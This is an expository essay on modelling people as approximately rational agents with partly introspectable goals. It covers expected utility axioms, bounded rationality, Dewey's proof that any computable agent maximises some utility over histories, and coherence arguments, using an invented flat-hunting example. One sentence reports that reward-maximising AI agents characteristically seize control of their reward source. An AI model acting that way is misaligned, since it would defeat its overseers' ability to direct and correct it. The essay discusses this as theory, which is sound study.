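# Modelling people as approximately rational agents whose goals are only partly open to introspection

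## The three parts of the model: goals, limits and self-knowledge

Decision theorists, economists and psychologists often describe a person as an agent who has goals and pursues them imperfectly. This description combines two older bodies of work. Between the eighteenth century and the 1940s, mathematicians and economists developed a theory of an ideal chooser, who has consistent preferences and always takes the option that serves them best. From the 1950s on, other researchers studied how real people depart from that ideal because they have little time, incomplete information and limited ability to calculate. People are also only partly aware of their own goals. Someone may know that they like quiet streets but not know how much extra rent a quiet street is worth to them.

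Ana, an invented person, rents a room and is looking for a flat. She has offers on two at the same rent, a central flat of 40 square metres that is 15 minutes from her work and an outer flat of 60 square metres that is 45 minutes away. She tells a friend that space matters most to her and that she does not much mind a commute, but then she takes the central flat.

Her friend could explain this in several ways. Ana may dislike commuting more than she realises. She may have described herself accurately and then chosen badly, perhaps because she saw the outer flat at the end of a tiring day. Or she may have responded to something in the central flat, such as morning light in the kitchen, that she would never think to mention. To decide between these explanations, a modeller has to specify what Ana values, how she acts on those values given her limits, and what she can correctly report about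 them.

A utility function represents what Ana values by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers. Suppose for simplicity that a flat's utility is its size in square metres minus *c* times its commute in minutes. The number *c* is an attribute weight, which sets how much one feature counts in her choice. The central flat then scores 40 − 15*c* and the outer flat 60 − 45*c*, so the central flat scores higher when *c* is greater than two-thirds. If Ana made no mistake in choosing the central flat, saving a minute of travel matters more to her than two-thirds of a square metre.

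That "if" is part of the rationality model, the assumed link from a person's utility function to their behaviour, including their errors. In the simplest rationality model, Ana always takes the flat with the highest utility. In a more realistic one, she usually does, or she takes the best of the few flats she has had time to visit. A utility function and a rationality model together determine a policy, which maps anything an agent might observe to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Ana's friend has observed only one choice from her policy, which also covers flats she will never see and what she would have done if the outer flat had been ten minutes closer or if she had seen it first.

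How much weight Ana's friend should give to what she says depends on how well she can introspect. In *Decision Theory*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Buchak doubts that people can find their precise utility functions by introspection, but they may still learn something about them. Ana may be right that she likes space, be wrong about how much a commute bothers her, and fail to mention the light. Her utility function is then partly inspectable, meaning that she can report some but not all of its content correctly. How much people get right is an empirical question.

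### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

Ana rarely knows exactly what she will get. Suppose the outer flat has a utility of 10 for her if a nearby railway line stays open and 2 if it closes, and she thinks there is a one in four chance it will close. The expected utility of taking the flat is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8.

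It is not obvious where the 10 and the 2 come from. Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts how economists such as Vilfredo Pareto came to doubt in the early twentieth century that such numbers mean anything. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, we learn only an order. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do 100, 0 and −8. Expected utility is an average that depends on the size of these numbers, so without a principled way to assign them, it is meaningless too.

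The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer in 1944 based on choices between gambles, rediscovering an idea that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had in 1926. Suppose a housing association allots flats by lottery. We give Ana's present room the utility 0 and the central flat the utility 1; both numbers are arbitrary. She then chooses between the outer flat for certain and a draw in which she wins the central flat with some probability and otherwise stays in her present room. If she is indifferent when the chance of winning is 80 per cent, the outer flat has utility 0.8. The method can also give utilities outside the range from 0 to 1. If she is indifferent between the central flat for certain and an even chance of a penthouse or her present room, the penthouse has utility 2, because half of 2 is 1, the utility of the central flat.

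The method works only if Ana's preferences have a certain structure, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out as axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she likes A at least as much as B, she likes a gamble with A as a prize at least as much as the same gamble with B in its place.

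Schwarz lists as a separate condition that only the final probabilities of the prizes matter to the agent, however many draws it takes to reach them. Other presentations build this condition in.

The theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a utility function *u* whose expected value ranks all gambles exactly as the person does. Any other function whose expected value gives the same ranking has the form *a* × *u* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero. The preferences therefore leave us free to choose the zero point and the size of the unit, as we are with temperature. Ten and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" means nothing on these scales. Calling the penthouse twice as good as the central flat is meaningless for the same reason. We can still compare the sizes of steps. Ana's step from her room to the outer flat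 (0.8) is four times her step from the outer flat to the central one (0.2), and it remains so if we multiply every utility by 10 and add 5.

This result is about what follows if the axioms hold, but real people often do not satisfy them. Buchak reports that in a pair of choices the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953, most people violate one of the axioms, at least if we describe the outcomes simply as sums of money.

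The theorem also doesn't imply that people who do satisfy the axioms calculate anything. In the construction above, Ana's preferences come first and the numbers record them. Schwarz points out that the rule "maximise expected utility" specifies which acts a person should choose, but not how they arrive at them. A musician who stopped to compute the expected utility of the next note would probably ruin the performance. Habit and routine can lead to the same choices with far less effort. Because the theorem doesn't require calculation, it also matters for people with poor self-knowledge. Someone could obey the axioms perfectly without knowing what their utility function contained, and an observer could still recover all of it from their choices.

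### Simon's bounded chooser

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon (1955) objected to how much the ideal requires of the chooser. The textbook "economic man" has impressively full knowledge of the relevant circumstances, stable and well-organised preferences, and enough computational skill to find the best option. He must be able to describe every possible outcome exactly, rank all the outcomes against one another, and treat each as certain or give it a definite probability. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or could do them, when a choice is at all complex. He allowed that the unconscious might make better decisions than the conscious mind, but without evidence for that, he thought it reasonable to look for a different process.

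Simon used chess to illustrate how hard it is to find the best move. From the middle of a game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways. Simon took two such positions and looked for a good move instead of the best one. He counted a move as good if it led to a clearly won position whatever the opponent replied. To find one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

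Simon applied the same idea to selling a house. An owner who receives offers one at a time could in principle calculate the best price to hold out for each day, which is the sale price they can expect if the house doesn't sell that day and they set every later price optimally. But this calculation requires nearly complete information about the offers that will arrive on all later days. Simon's owner instead starts with a high asking price and adjusts it in response to the offers received until one meets it. This price is an aspiration level, and Simon later called the strategy satisficing.

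Ana could search for a flat this way, taking the first one with at least 35 square metres and a commute of no more than half an hour. Of the two flats, only the central one qualifies. If she chose this way, her friend can no longer conclude that saving a minute of travel is worth more to her than two-thirds of a square metre, because she never weighed travel time against space.

Simon's argument is about more than calculation. He remarked that an organism does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. A modeller can accept this point about self-knowledge and still give Ana a utility function, part of which she will discover only by living in the flat. Simon also described someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, and held that people in general have no set of weights for adding such things together. This is harder for a modeller to accommodate.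 If Ana has no *c*, the problem is in the utility function itself, and a modeller who writes one down for her is assuming weights that Simon denied people have.

Much later work keeps the utility function but treats the person as a bounded agent, one that pursues its goals with limited time, memory, attention and information. Schwarz imagines offering someone £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. They only have to say "181 and 457", which follows from arithmetic they already accept, but almost nobody could work it out in time. A modeller who ignored this limit would have to conclude from their failure that they did not want the money.

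### Predicting, explaining, and saying what someone wants

How much detail the model needs depends on its use. An economist may only want to predict which flats people will rent, and Milton Friedman defended the view in 1953 that if such predictions are right, the process behind people's decisions does not matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, anyone who describes people as behaving "as if" they maximised utility concedes that they do not actually do so. Simon thought the process did matter, and in his 1978 Nobel lecture he complained that Friedman and other distinguished economists had left the study of how people decide to other disciplines.

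The disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose Ana searches for flats on one website many times and always picks the one nearest to her work. She may be minimising her commute, or the website may list the nearest flats first and she may stop at the first one that is good enough. Both accounts predict the same choices until the website changes its sorting order. After that, only the account that describes how she actually chooses will still predict her choices correctly.

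Saying what Ana wants is a different task. Suppose she goes abroad and asks a friend to choose a flat for her. A friend who copied her behaviour would also copy her haste and oversights, so the friend needs to know her utility function separately from her errors. Buchak calls this the interpretive use of decision theory and contrasts it with the descriptive use, which includes predictable mistakes in the model because people make them. Interpreters leave those mistakes out of their account of what the person wants. For example, someone who usually gets up at seven to run but occasionally sleeps through the alarm still prefers to run.

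Buchak proposes finding the consistent set of preferences closest to the ones a person actually shows, and inferring their desires from that set. She gives three possible meanings of "closest": the set that changes the fewest preferences, the set that keeps the values the person would endorse when thinking clearly, or the set that best fits other facts about them, such as what they say. These meanings can give different answers in Ana's case. Her choice already fits a consistent set of preferences, so if the aim is to change as few as possible, none need to change and the central flat was right for her. If what she says is also taken into account, the outer flat was the right choice.

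The interpretive use of the model also depends on people having a utility function to discover. Some theorists regard utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, with no hidden quantity behind it. Others take it to be psychologically real, something like strength of desire. Even if they are right, the project could fail. Some critics of the model believe that people's desires shift with every change in how a choice is presented, which would mean that people have no single utility function.

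Presentation does affect choice. If a third flat were added to Ana's list, with 55 square metres and a 50-minute commute, she would have no reason to take it, because the outer flat is better on both counts. Yet adding an option like this tends to draw people towards the one it resembles. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people chose between gambles such as an 83 per cent chance of $12 and a 67 per cent chance of $15. The experimenters added a third gamble that was plainly worse than one of the two, and in a paired problem they added one that was plainly worse than the other. In about 20 per cent of cases, people switched between the paired problems, each time choosing the gamble that was plainly better than the added one.

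Howes and colleagues showed that people could maximise value and still show such reversals, which many psychologists have taken as proof that people do not maximise value. Their model person has fixed, consistent values but calculates the value of each option with random error. The model person can also compare options feature by feature, again with some error. Seeing that the outer flat clearly beats another one is slight evidence that the outer flat is good, and someone unsure of their own values does well to use it. The model person earns more on average by using both kinds of information than by using the calculation alone, and reverses preferences in the conditions where people do.

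Aronowitz, in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, accepts the model's mathematics but questions how its parts are labelled. Howes and colleagues treat Ana's preferences as stable but hidden, so that she has difficulty reading them. One could equally say that her preference is her tendency to give one answer or another when she consults herself. Her preferences would then not be hidden, and she would always act on them, but they would not form a consistent ranking. Both descriptions start from the same information and produce the same choices. Aronowitz expects general considerations such as simplicity to favour hidden preferences for someone whose behaviour is very regular and tendencies for someone whose behaviour is erratic; human choice lies between these extremes.

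Ana's behaviour alone is therefore not enough to tell her goals from her limits. Her friend also has to assume something about how rational she is, and any conclusion about her goals depends heavily on that assumption. The essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* concludes that any values will fit what a person does, given a suitable assumption about rationality.

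## Why any computable behaviour can be written as utility maximisation

A similar problem arises if a modeller assumes that people make no errors and always take the option with the highest utility. Some utility function will fit whatever they do, as long as the modeller is free to choose what the function ranges over.

Ana's utility function gave a number to each flat, based on its size and commute. But a utility function can also give a number to a flat together with the way she found it, or to everything she has seen and done up to the day she moves in. The more detail its inputs include, the more behaviour it can fit. A utility function over complete histories can fit any behaviour that a computer program could produce.

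### Dewey's construction

An early draft of Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), a paper on the design of very capable artificial agents, contains a short proof that every agent can be described as maximising a utility function that rates whole histories. Dewey was comparing such agents with agents that maximise a reward signal from outside, which characteristically take control of the source of their rewards. He would have liked to find a characteristic behaviour for utility maximisers too, but there is none, because the description fits every agent.

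Time in this setting runs in steps. At each step the agent acts and then observes something, and its history is the list of everything it has done and observed so far. An agent A is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action. Suppose A will act *m* times. Dewey's utility function scores a complete history *h* as follows:

1. For each step *n*, run A on the part of the history before that step and note which action it returns.
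2. Compare that action with the one in the history at step *n*.
3. If the two match at every step from 1 to *m*, the history has utility 1. Otherwise it has utility 0.

In symbols, let *y*ₙ be the action at step *n* and *h*₍<ₙ₎ be everything before it. Then U(*h*) = 1 if *y*ₙ = A(*h*₍<ₙ₎) for every *n*, and U(*h*) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose an agent maximises the expected value of U. It ends with utility 1 if it does what A would do at every step, whatever it observes, and 0 if it departs from A even once. Its best plan is therefore to copy A throughout.

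Satisficing, which Simon proposed as an alternative to maximising, can be written as utility maximisation. Ana's rule is to take the first flat that is good enough. We give utility 1 to every history in which she turns down flats until she finds one that is good enough and then takes it, and utility 0 to all other histories. Ana now maximises utility, although she searches exactly as she did before.

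The proof leaves a small gap. After one departure from A, every continuation has utility 0, so all actions are equally good under U. But A's policy includes what it would do after a departure. A modeller can reproduce that part of the policy by defining utility as the number of steps at which the agent's action matches A's. Copying A is then always the best plan, even after earlier departures.

Computability matters because someone has to be able to calculate U. If A is computable, a universal computer can run it on each part of a history and check for matches. A maximiser can be indifferent to choosing at random but never strictly prefers it, because the expected utility of tossing a coin between two actions is the average of their expected utilities, which is never higher than that of the better action. The construction can still reproduce an agent that behaves erratically if A itself generates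 the randomness, as a computer does when it calculates pseudo-random numbers from a starting value.

### An agent that always refuses and one that goes in circles

Some simple agents look like counterexamples. Manfred, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, proposed two in the comments on ChrisHallquist's *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012).

One of Manfred's examples is a machine that answers every offer with "I would prefer not to", like the clerk in Herman Melville's story *Bartleby*. Suppose the machine's utility depends only on its present internal state, and someone offers to put it into a state with higher utility. A maximiser that believed the offer would accept, but this machine refuses.

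Dewey's function handles this case because it assigns utilities to histories. If the machine receives three offers, it can answer in eight ways. The history with three refusals has utility 1 and the others have utility 0. No offer can raise the machine's utility, because accepting one would lower it to 0. Manfred granted that a maximiser of this kind can always refuse.

Manfred's other machine has three memory states and moves from A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. A person who would always swap flat A for flat B, B for C, and C for A would behave the same way. No utility function over flats can represent these choices, because B would need a higher utility than A, C a higher utility than B, and A a higher utility than C, so A's utility would have to be higher than itself.

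Tim Tyler, another contributor to the thread, answered that the utilities can depend on where the machine is now:

| Present state | Utility of A next | Utility of B next | Utility of C next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the machine always moves to the state with the highest number in its row, it goes round the cycle. Manfred objected that Tyler's table has nine entries, while a function of three states should have three. Dewey's version goes further and gives utility 1 to the whole sequence A, B, C, A and so on. Someone who has gone round once is back in flat A, but their history is longer than before, so it has not repeated.

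Manfred also pointed out that Dewey's setting assumes unlimited memory, which a three-state machine lacks. This is a good reason to doubt that the machine itself uses such a function, but a modeller with more memory can still use the function to describe the machine.

In both examples, the description of the outcomes changed but the behaviour did not. The person who keeps swapping flats has inconsistent preferences if the outcomes are flats, but consistent ones if the outcomes are sequences of moves.

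### Tyler and Kennaway on applying the result to people

Tyler argued on LessWrong for several years that all this applies to human beings. In the thread under ChrisHallquist's post, he wrote that utility maximisation can model "the actions of any computable agent", including people. The utility function has to be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any program. The claim also assumes that a computer could in principle reproduce what a person does. David Gerard, another commenter, found the claim highly questionable for humans. He thought the function would have to include time as a variable over the person's whole life, which would make it practically impossible to calculate.

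Tyler gave a recipe for writing any computable behaviour as utility maximisation. We start with a working model M of the person, such as decision field theory, a psychological theory in which support for each option builds up over time until one is chosen. At each moment we list everything the person could do, give utility 1 to the action M predicts and 0 to every other action, and choose the action with the highest utility. This "wrapper" turns M into a utility maximiser that behaves exactly as M does and is no harder to compute.

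Richard Kennaway replied that this was a "Texas Sharpshooter" utility function, named after the joke about a man who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Tyler's recipe labels an action 1 only after M has picked it. Kennaway argued that nobody can use a number to choose an action if they must know the action to work out the number, so the utility step plays no part in producing the behaviour. He also thought that the parts of a model should correspond to parts of the thing it models, and nothing in a person corresponds to these labels.

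Whether the function is available only in hindsight depends on what the modeller starts with. Suppose Ana's friend has only a record of her last 40 choices. The friend can label each of those choices 1, but can't label a flat Ana will see tomorrow until she accepts or rejects it. Kennaway's objection is right in this case, since the function only restates the record. Now suppose the friend has a program that predicts Ana's choices well. The friend can run it tonight to work out tomorrow's utilities. The function then makes predictions, but they come from the program and repeat any mistakes it makes about Ana.

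Tyler's argument establishes that a utility function of this kind exists. A critic can't use a pattern of behaviour to prove that people don't maximise any utility function unless the critic also limits what the function may range over. But no behaviour can support the claim that people are maximisers in this sense either, because some such function would have fitted whatever Ana chose.

Tyler also believed that the utility framework was useful because it would let us compare very different agents and, by separating an agent's utility function from its beliefs, distinguish the part of the agent that is fixed from the part that changes with its surroundings. The wrapper does not separate the two. In Dewey's construction, copying A has an expected utility of 1 whatever the maximiser believes about the world, so its beliefs don't affect what it does. Everything that affects A's behaviour, including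 A's own beliefs, memory and haste, is inside U, so comparing two such functions means comparing two entire agents.

The wrapped model is least useful for saying what someone wants. If Ana misreads an advertisement and rents the wrong flat, the model assigns utility 1 to her misreading. People in this model never make mistakes, so it can't help a friend who wants to choose a flat for Ana without repeating her mistake. Perfect rationality paired with a utility function that rewards whatever the person does is one of several degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour.

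Utility maximisation is one of many universal model classes, which are families of models that can reproduce the behaviour of every computable agent. The programs in any general-purpose programming language form another, and a large enough look-up table also works if the number of situations is limited. In an online discussion of Dewey's draft (Welch and Tyler, 2011), Curt Welch insisted that Dewey's utility maximisers were really reward maximisers. Tyler thought both kinds of agent were universal, because a suitably trained reward maximiser can also produce practically any finite series of actions. A modeller who chooses utility functions over these alternatives therefore needs a reason other than generality.

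### How much longer the wrapped description is

Other critics on LessWrong accepted that utility functions could model anyone but thought they would use more information than necessary. One compared them to the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy. Enough spheres can reproduce the movements of the planets, but Newton's theory does it with far less information. The critic argued that a description of a person in terms of interests and tolerances would similarly be shorter than one in terms of utility.

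A comment on *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, another LessWrong post, sketches an alternative in which people mostly act to keep what they perceive, including their own feelings, within tolerable limits, and do not maximise anything. Another commenter asked what such a person does when several options keep everything within the limits, or when none does. Without answers to these questions, we can't say how long a full description of a person would be under this theory.

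A utility function can be described briefly if a short program can calculate the utility of any possible history. The worry about length is reasonable if the function is written as a table, which is how Manfred described it starting out, with one number for every possible history of the universe. Even someone who makes only 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible histories. Tyler replied that such a program makes the table unnecessary, claiming that the shortest utility-based description of an agent is never more than slightly longer than the shortest description of any kind.

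Let *L* be the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour. The wrapper adds *c* bits of code to list the possible actions, label them and pick the one with the highest label, and *c* is the same for everyone. The shortest utility-maximising program is therefore no longer than *L* + *c*, and no shorter than *L* because it also reproduces the person's behaviour. If *L* were a million bits and *c* a thousand, the utility-based description would be at most 0.1 per cent longer.

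A utility-based description of a person therefore need not be much longer than a direct description of their behaviour, at least if the utility function may range over histories. Someone who always prefers the shorter of two programs would still choose M, which produces the behaviour directly, over M with the wrapper that recasts it as utility maximisation. But the difference in length does not grow as behaviour becomes more complicated, and it depends on the programming language, so simplicity alone is a weak reason to reject the utility-based description.

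The critics are still right that the utility function doesn't make the model any shorter, because a wrapped model is short only if M is short. One of them compared Tyler's proposal to a new file format that stores the same information as the old one in a few more bytes and has no advantage over it.

A model also compresses data only if it treats some data as more likely than others. Suppose Ana is about to make ten choices, each between two flats. She could make them in 1,024 ways, and recording which one occurred takes ten bits. If we learn that she maximises some utility function over histories, all 1,024 remain possible and we have no new reason to favour any of them. A modeller could assume that short programs are more likely than long ones, which would make some patterns more likely, but that assumption would help just as much without any mention of utility.

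### Shah on coherence and goals

Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* uses the same fact to answer coherence arguments, which many writers use to defend expected utility theory. As Shah explains, these arguments hold that anyone who departs from the theory is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. Suppose the person who keeps swapping flats pays £10 for each swap. After three swaps they are back in flat A and £30 poorer, so they would have done better to stay there.

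Shah denies that a coherent agent, one that avoids all such losses, must be pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed agent as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the reasoning behind Shah's view. Any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. The person swapping flats, for example, may like going round in circles enough to think it worth £30. Coherence therefore can't rule out behaviour without goals.

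One reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts this reasoning but holds that it misses an important connection between goals and coherence in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Grace argues that coherence arguments can discourage behaviour that they permit. The person swapping flats shows how this might work. Suppose they care about where they live and about money, and notice that they have paid £30 to end up where they began. They could become consistent by learning to enjoy the swapping for its own sake. But they have no reason to want that, whereas settling on a ranking of the flats would save them money.

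This account of how someone might become more consistent is plausible and compatible with Shah's argument. It works because we assumed that the person cares about flats and money. Someone who cared only about the sequence of swaps would feel no pressure to change. The pressure towards goals therefore comes from coherence combined with an assumption about what the utility function ranges over.

Others have replied to Shah that physical limits exclude most behaviour without goals. An agent that acted with no pattern would need something like a huge look-up table, which no brain or computer could store. These limits do exclude patternless behaviour, but they still allow agents without goals in the ordinary sense, such as the machine that refuses every offer, which needs only a very short program.

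### Restrictions that give a utility function content

To say something about a person, then, a utility function has to exclude some of the things they might do. Suppose Ana looks at five flats and chooses between every possible pair of them, which makes ten choices. Leaving out ties, the number of patterns a perfectly rational Ana could show depends on what her utility function may range over:

| What utility may depend on | Patterns it can fit, out of 1,024 |
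|---|---|
| The whole history | 1,024 |
| Only which flat she gets | 120 |
| Only the flat's size and commute, with one attribute weight | At most 11 |

The 120 patterns are the possible rankings of five flats (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The 11 come from varying *c*, which is again the attribute weight on Ana's commute. Each pair of flats has at most one break-even value of *c*, such as two-thirds for the central and outer flats. Ten break-even values divide the possible values of *c* into at most 11 ranges, and within each range she makes the same ten choices. If she chose by tossing a coin, the model with one weight would fit her choices at most about 1 per cent of the time. A good fit is therefore evidence for this model, but it would not be evidence for the model that ranges over histories. Economists have developed numerical measures of this kind of flexibility.

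The number of patterns falls from 1,024 to 120 if utility can depend only on outcomes, not on the history that led to them. Someone whose choices go in circles can then no longer be described as maximising utility. *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes a similar restriction for artificial agents. The agent first uses its history to infer a model of its environment, then calculates utility from that model. Two histories that lead to the same model therefore get the same utility, even if the agent acted differently in each.

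A thermostat shows what this restriction adds. Kennaway once challenged Tyler to state a thermostat's utility function. Dewey's version, which can't be wrong, gives utility 1 to histories in which the heating goes on whenever the sensor reads below 20 degrees and off otherwise. If we instead say that the thermostat gets the most utility when the room is at 20 degrees, we could be wrong. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to a cooling unit by mistake. An agent that wanted a warm room and understood the wiring would leave the unit off when the room was cold, but the thermostat will switch it on. The outcome-based function makes a false prediction, which shows that the thermostat does not pursue a temperature in the way a person might. Ana would pass the same kind of test if her usual bus changed its route and she took a different one to work.

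Excluding history altogether would be too strict. Someone who has just eaten a peanut butter sandwich may well want jam next, and a utility function over sandwiches alone can't represent that. Schwarz discusses other cases in which reasonable people seem to violate expected utility theory because the outcomes are too narrowly described. In one, from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest chooses a small slice over a medium one, but takes the medium one if there is also a large slice. No ranking of slices by size fits both choices. In another, from Mark Machina, a mother with one treat and two children wants to give it out fairly, for instance by tossing a coin. If the only outcomes are which child gets the treat, tossing a coin can't be better than giving it to the child she slightly favours, or to either child if she favours neither.

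A modeller can save the theory in both cases by describing the outcomes more fully. The guest's outcomes then include whether they took the largest slice, and the mother's include whether the children had an equal chance. People seem to care about both. But if a modeller adds detail whenever a choice doesn't fit, the outcomes will gradually turn into histories, and the model will again fit everything. To avoid this, the extra detail has to predict something in other situations. If the guest cares about politeness, they should also avoid taking the largest piece of chicken.

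The number of patterns falls from 120 to 11 because the model uses few attributes. Adding the morning light in the kitchen to Ana's utility function may be sensible, but each new attribute gives the modeller another weight to adjust. If every flat had its own attribute, the weights could produce any of the 120 rankings. Using too few attributes is also a problem. *Fake Utility Functions*, an essay on attempts to reduce morality to a single principle, compares the hope of finding a simple utility function for human morality to the hope of compressing a large computer file to ten bits. A person's taste in flats is presumably simpler than their morality, but a model with only size and commute is still likely to leave out things that matter to them, and may mistakenly attribute the effects of those things to size or commute.

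The attribute weights also have to stay the same from one situation to the next. One contributor to the LessWrong debate noted that, if all else fails, a utility function can depend on the time, as with a strong preference for sneezing at 3:15:03 pm on 8 October 2011. A preference like this fits one event and predicts nothing else. Similarly, Ana's first ten choices help us predict her eleventh if *c* stays the same, but not if it can take any value at each new choice. A modeller can still allow for changes in taste. If Ana cares more about space once she has a child, *c* can change at that point, provided the new value also holds for her later choices.

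Real people do not always satisfy these restrictions. If people always choose the best option, no utility function over gambles alone can produce the preference reversals that Howes and colleagues discuss. One way to account for the reversals is to let utility depend on what else is available, so that Ana would value the central flat differently when a worse flat was on the list. Howes and colleagues instead keep the values fixed and assume that people make errors in calculating them. This helps the friend choosing a flat on Ana's behalf, who can then use a single set of values whichever flats are on the market.

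## What a person can compute about their own goals

A utility function may fit someone's choices even if they could never calculate it. How likely this is depends on how much a person can compute. With enough time and paper, a person can compute anything a computer can.

A person can act as a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, by following the program's instructions with a pencil. When Alan Turing described his abstract machine in 1936, the word "computer" still meant someone who did calculations for a living, and he modelled the machine on such a person. This person works on squared paper, looks at only a few squares at a time and has a finite number of states of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the person writes, where they look next and which state of mind follows. The machine has a tape in place of the paper and internal states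 in place of the states of mind.

People could therefore follow any utility function that a computer can calculate. Ana could score flats by a stranger's tastes if someone wrote the rules down for her. With enough time, she could also compute Dewey's function, which scores a whole history by checking it against an agent's program. But a person can follow a utility function without having it as a goal, just as someone can carry out a program for losing at chess without wanting to lose. Following a function this way also requires a written program, and Ana has none for her own tastes.

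Without paper, Ana has only her brain's finite memory. She can't act on a difference between two histories if she has forgotten it and nothing around her records it. But she can still care about that difference. For example, she may want to have kept a promise she no longer remembers making.

Being able to compute the right answer eventually may also be of little use. In *We should only look for the Computational Mind…*, Petters and Jung (2024) accept that no programming language can compute more functions than a Turing machine, but argue that the standard Turing machine leaves out much that matters about minds, such as acting in real time and exchanging information with the world. Someone else may rent the flat while Ana is still calculating, and what she asks at one viewing affects what she learns at the next.

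The difficulty and limits of computing something about a goal depend on whether the task is to evaluate one outcome, work out from a program what it maximises, or find the best option.

### Evaluating an outcome

If Ana knows her attribute weight *c*, she can score a flat with one multiplication and one subtraction. If she doesn't, she may still be able to find the flat's utility by asking herself what she would choose. Camara (2021) proves a general version of this in *Computationally Tractable Choice*. Suppose someone's choices maximise expected utility and they can choose quickly between any two gambles. A program can then use those choices in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method to calculate any outcome's utility quickly and as precisely as we like.

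Ten questions about gambles can locate a utility between 0 and 1 to within a thousandth, if each answer halves the remaining range. Ana could ask herself these questions without knowing the formula behind her choices. The method requires her imagined choices to satisfy the axioms and to match the ones she would really make.

An option is hard to evaluate when its description doesn't make clear what matters about it. Camara imagines a holding company that offers an investor a share in its transport businesses. The company says only that profits will be high if a certain set of places can all be visited on a route of a given length. The investor has just two options, to accept or refuse, but comparing them requires solving a route-planning problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

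Evaluating an outcome can even be impossible if the outcome is a complete world that never ends. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski criticises "reductive utility", a view of rational preference in which outcomes are complete physical descriptions of the universe and an agent's utility function is a computable function of them. This means that a program can calculate the utility of any world to within any margin of error. The program has to stop at some point, so it can read only a finite part of the description, and the unread part can change the utility by no more than the margin of error. Any world that matches a given one for long enough must therefore have nearly the same utility.

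Demski describes a preference that is easy to state, but whose utility no program can calculate for every world. An agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever pushes a button, and −10 if it never does. We can write each world as a string of digits, with a 0 for each day before the push and a 1 for the day of the push. To calculate the utility, a program looks for the 1. If the string contains only zeros, the program searches forever, because no finite number of zeros proves that a 1 will never come.

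Demski argues that a rational agent can still have this preference, because it never needs to score a complete world. In an alternative theory by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, an agent gives probabilities and values directly to events, such as "I push the button at some point". An event's value must equal the average value of the ways it could happen, weighted by how likely each is if the event occurs. An agent that sees an 80 per cent chance that it will push the button at some point therefore values its situation at 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10) = 6. Each day without a push makes an eventual push less likely and lowers this value, so the agent can work out that it does best to push the button at once, without inspecting an endless row of zeros.

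Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to logical and mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that does not make it too easy to exploit with a series of bets. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button for ever while always expecting to push it later, which Demski considers an unsolved problem. In a review posted with the essay, the reviewer questions whether anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and objects that the essay doesn't explain in what language the agent forms its propositions or how it updates their values.

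The button poses little problem for a model of people, since a human life has a finite number of days and a program could check them all. But valuing events directly seems closer to how people think. If Ana's utility function ranged over physical descriptions of the universe, it would have to include a procedure for recognising a quiet street from the positions of particles. She can value living on a quiet street without such a procedure. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

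### Working out what a program maximises

Suppose Ana's friend had a program that made exactly the choices Ana would make. The friend could always write down Dewey's function for the program without understanding it, and would understand it no better afterwards. The friend would learn more by finding out whether the program always picks the larger of two flats or maximises some other particular function of size and commute.

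The mathematician Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s that no general method can answer such questions for every program. His proof covers all properties that concern what a program does rather than how it is written, except those that every program has or that none has.

To see why, suppose an inspector could examine any program and tell us whether it always picks the larger flat. Take any other program P, and build a new program Q as follows:

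1. Q runs P and ignores the result.
2. If P stops, Q picks the larger flat.

Q always picks the larger flat if P stops, and never picks anything if P runs for ever. We could therefore use the inspector's verdict on Q to find out whether P stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the inspector can't exist. The same argument works if Q picks flats by any other rule.

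Rice's theorem rules out only a method that gives the right answer for every program. The friend might well be able to analyse one particular program, especially if its author wrote it clearly, or use a method that sometimes gives no answer. The theorem also doesn't explain why people know only some of their own goals, because Ana's introspection has to work only on Ana. Psychologists have to find out by experiment how well it works.

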